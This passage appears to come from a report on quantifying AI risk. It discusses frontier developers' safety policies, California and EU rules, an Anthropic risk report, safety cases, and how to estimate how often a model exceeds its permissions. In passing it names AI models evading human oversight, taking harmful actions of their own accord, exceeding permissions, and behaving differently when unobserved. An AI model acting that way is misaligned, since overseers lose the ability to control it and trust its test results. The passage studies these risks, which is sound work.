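The defence works well for ransomware, where criminals attack every week and losses can be compared from year to year. It works much less well for a catastrophe that has never happened, because decades without one are consistent with almost any small probability. The ranges also cover only uncertainty about the factors in the model and exclude completely new kinds of attack, which Murray and colleagues acknowledge would need a different method. A fair presentation of their ransomware result would give the range first, state that it excludes such attacks, and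 round $102 million to $100 million.

### What frontier developers put into numbers

Developers of frontier systems mostly measure capabilities instead of risk. In their safety policies, they describe dangerous abilities, tests for those abilities and the precautions required if a model has them. Murray and colleagues object that this does not show how much the precautions reduce the risk, or whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A model that can find faults in software is more dangerous when many criminals have access to it, even though its test score is the same.

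OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers "systemic" risks, a term that includes both the catastrophic risks in California's frontier AI law and the systemic risks in the EU AI Act. It applies to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models used only inside the company, where the concern is that a model might evade human oversight.

California's law defines a risk as catastrophic if a frontier model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models asks developers to estimate both probability and severity, but lets them use words, bands or numbers. Neither the law nor the code sets a maximum acceptable probability like aviation's $10^{-9}$ per hour.

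In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic assessed whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might take harmful actions of its own accord that contributed to a later catastrophe. Such reports include measured results from individual tests, but Anthropic expressed its overall conclusion in words, describing the risk as very low but not negligible. That conclusion depended on a judgement about how far good behaviour in tests predicts good behaviour elsewhere, and the report gave no probability for that judgement.

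Developers have also begun to adopt safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie a safety case to deployment in a given context. This is difficult to apply to a general-purpose model because nobody can list its contexts in advance. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that assessors may choose a convenient, narrow context and overlook risks outside it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the idea to training. Training matters because a capable model can act on computers before anyone decides to release it.

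A developer could replace "very low" with a figure such as one chance in 10,000 a year, but nobody could wait long enough to confirm it. By the rule of three, confirming it from experience would take 30,000 years of use of comparable models without a catastrophe. Developers can measure less severe events much sooner, such as how often a model exceeds its permissions during ordinary work. If a company checks 300,000 randomly chosen tasks and finds no such case, it can claim with 95% confidence that the model does this in fewer than one task in 100,000, provided that the checks would have found every case and the model behaves the same way when nobody is checking.
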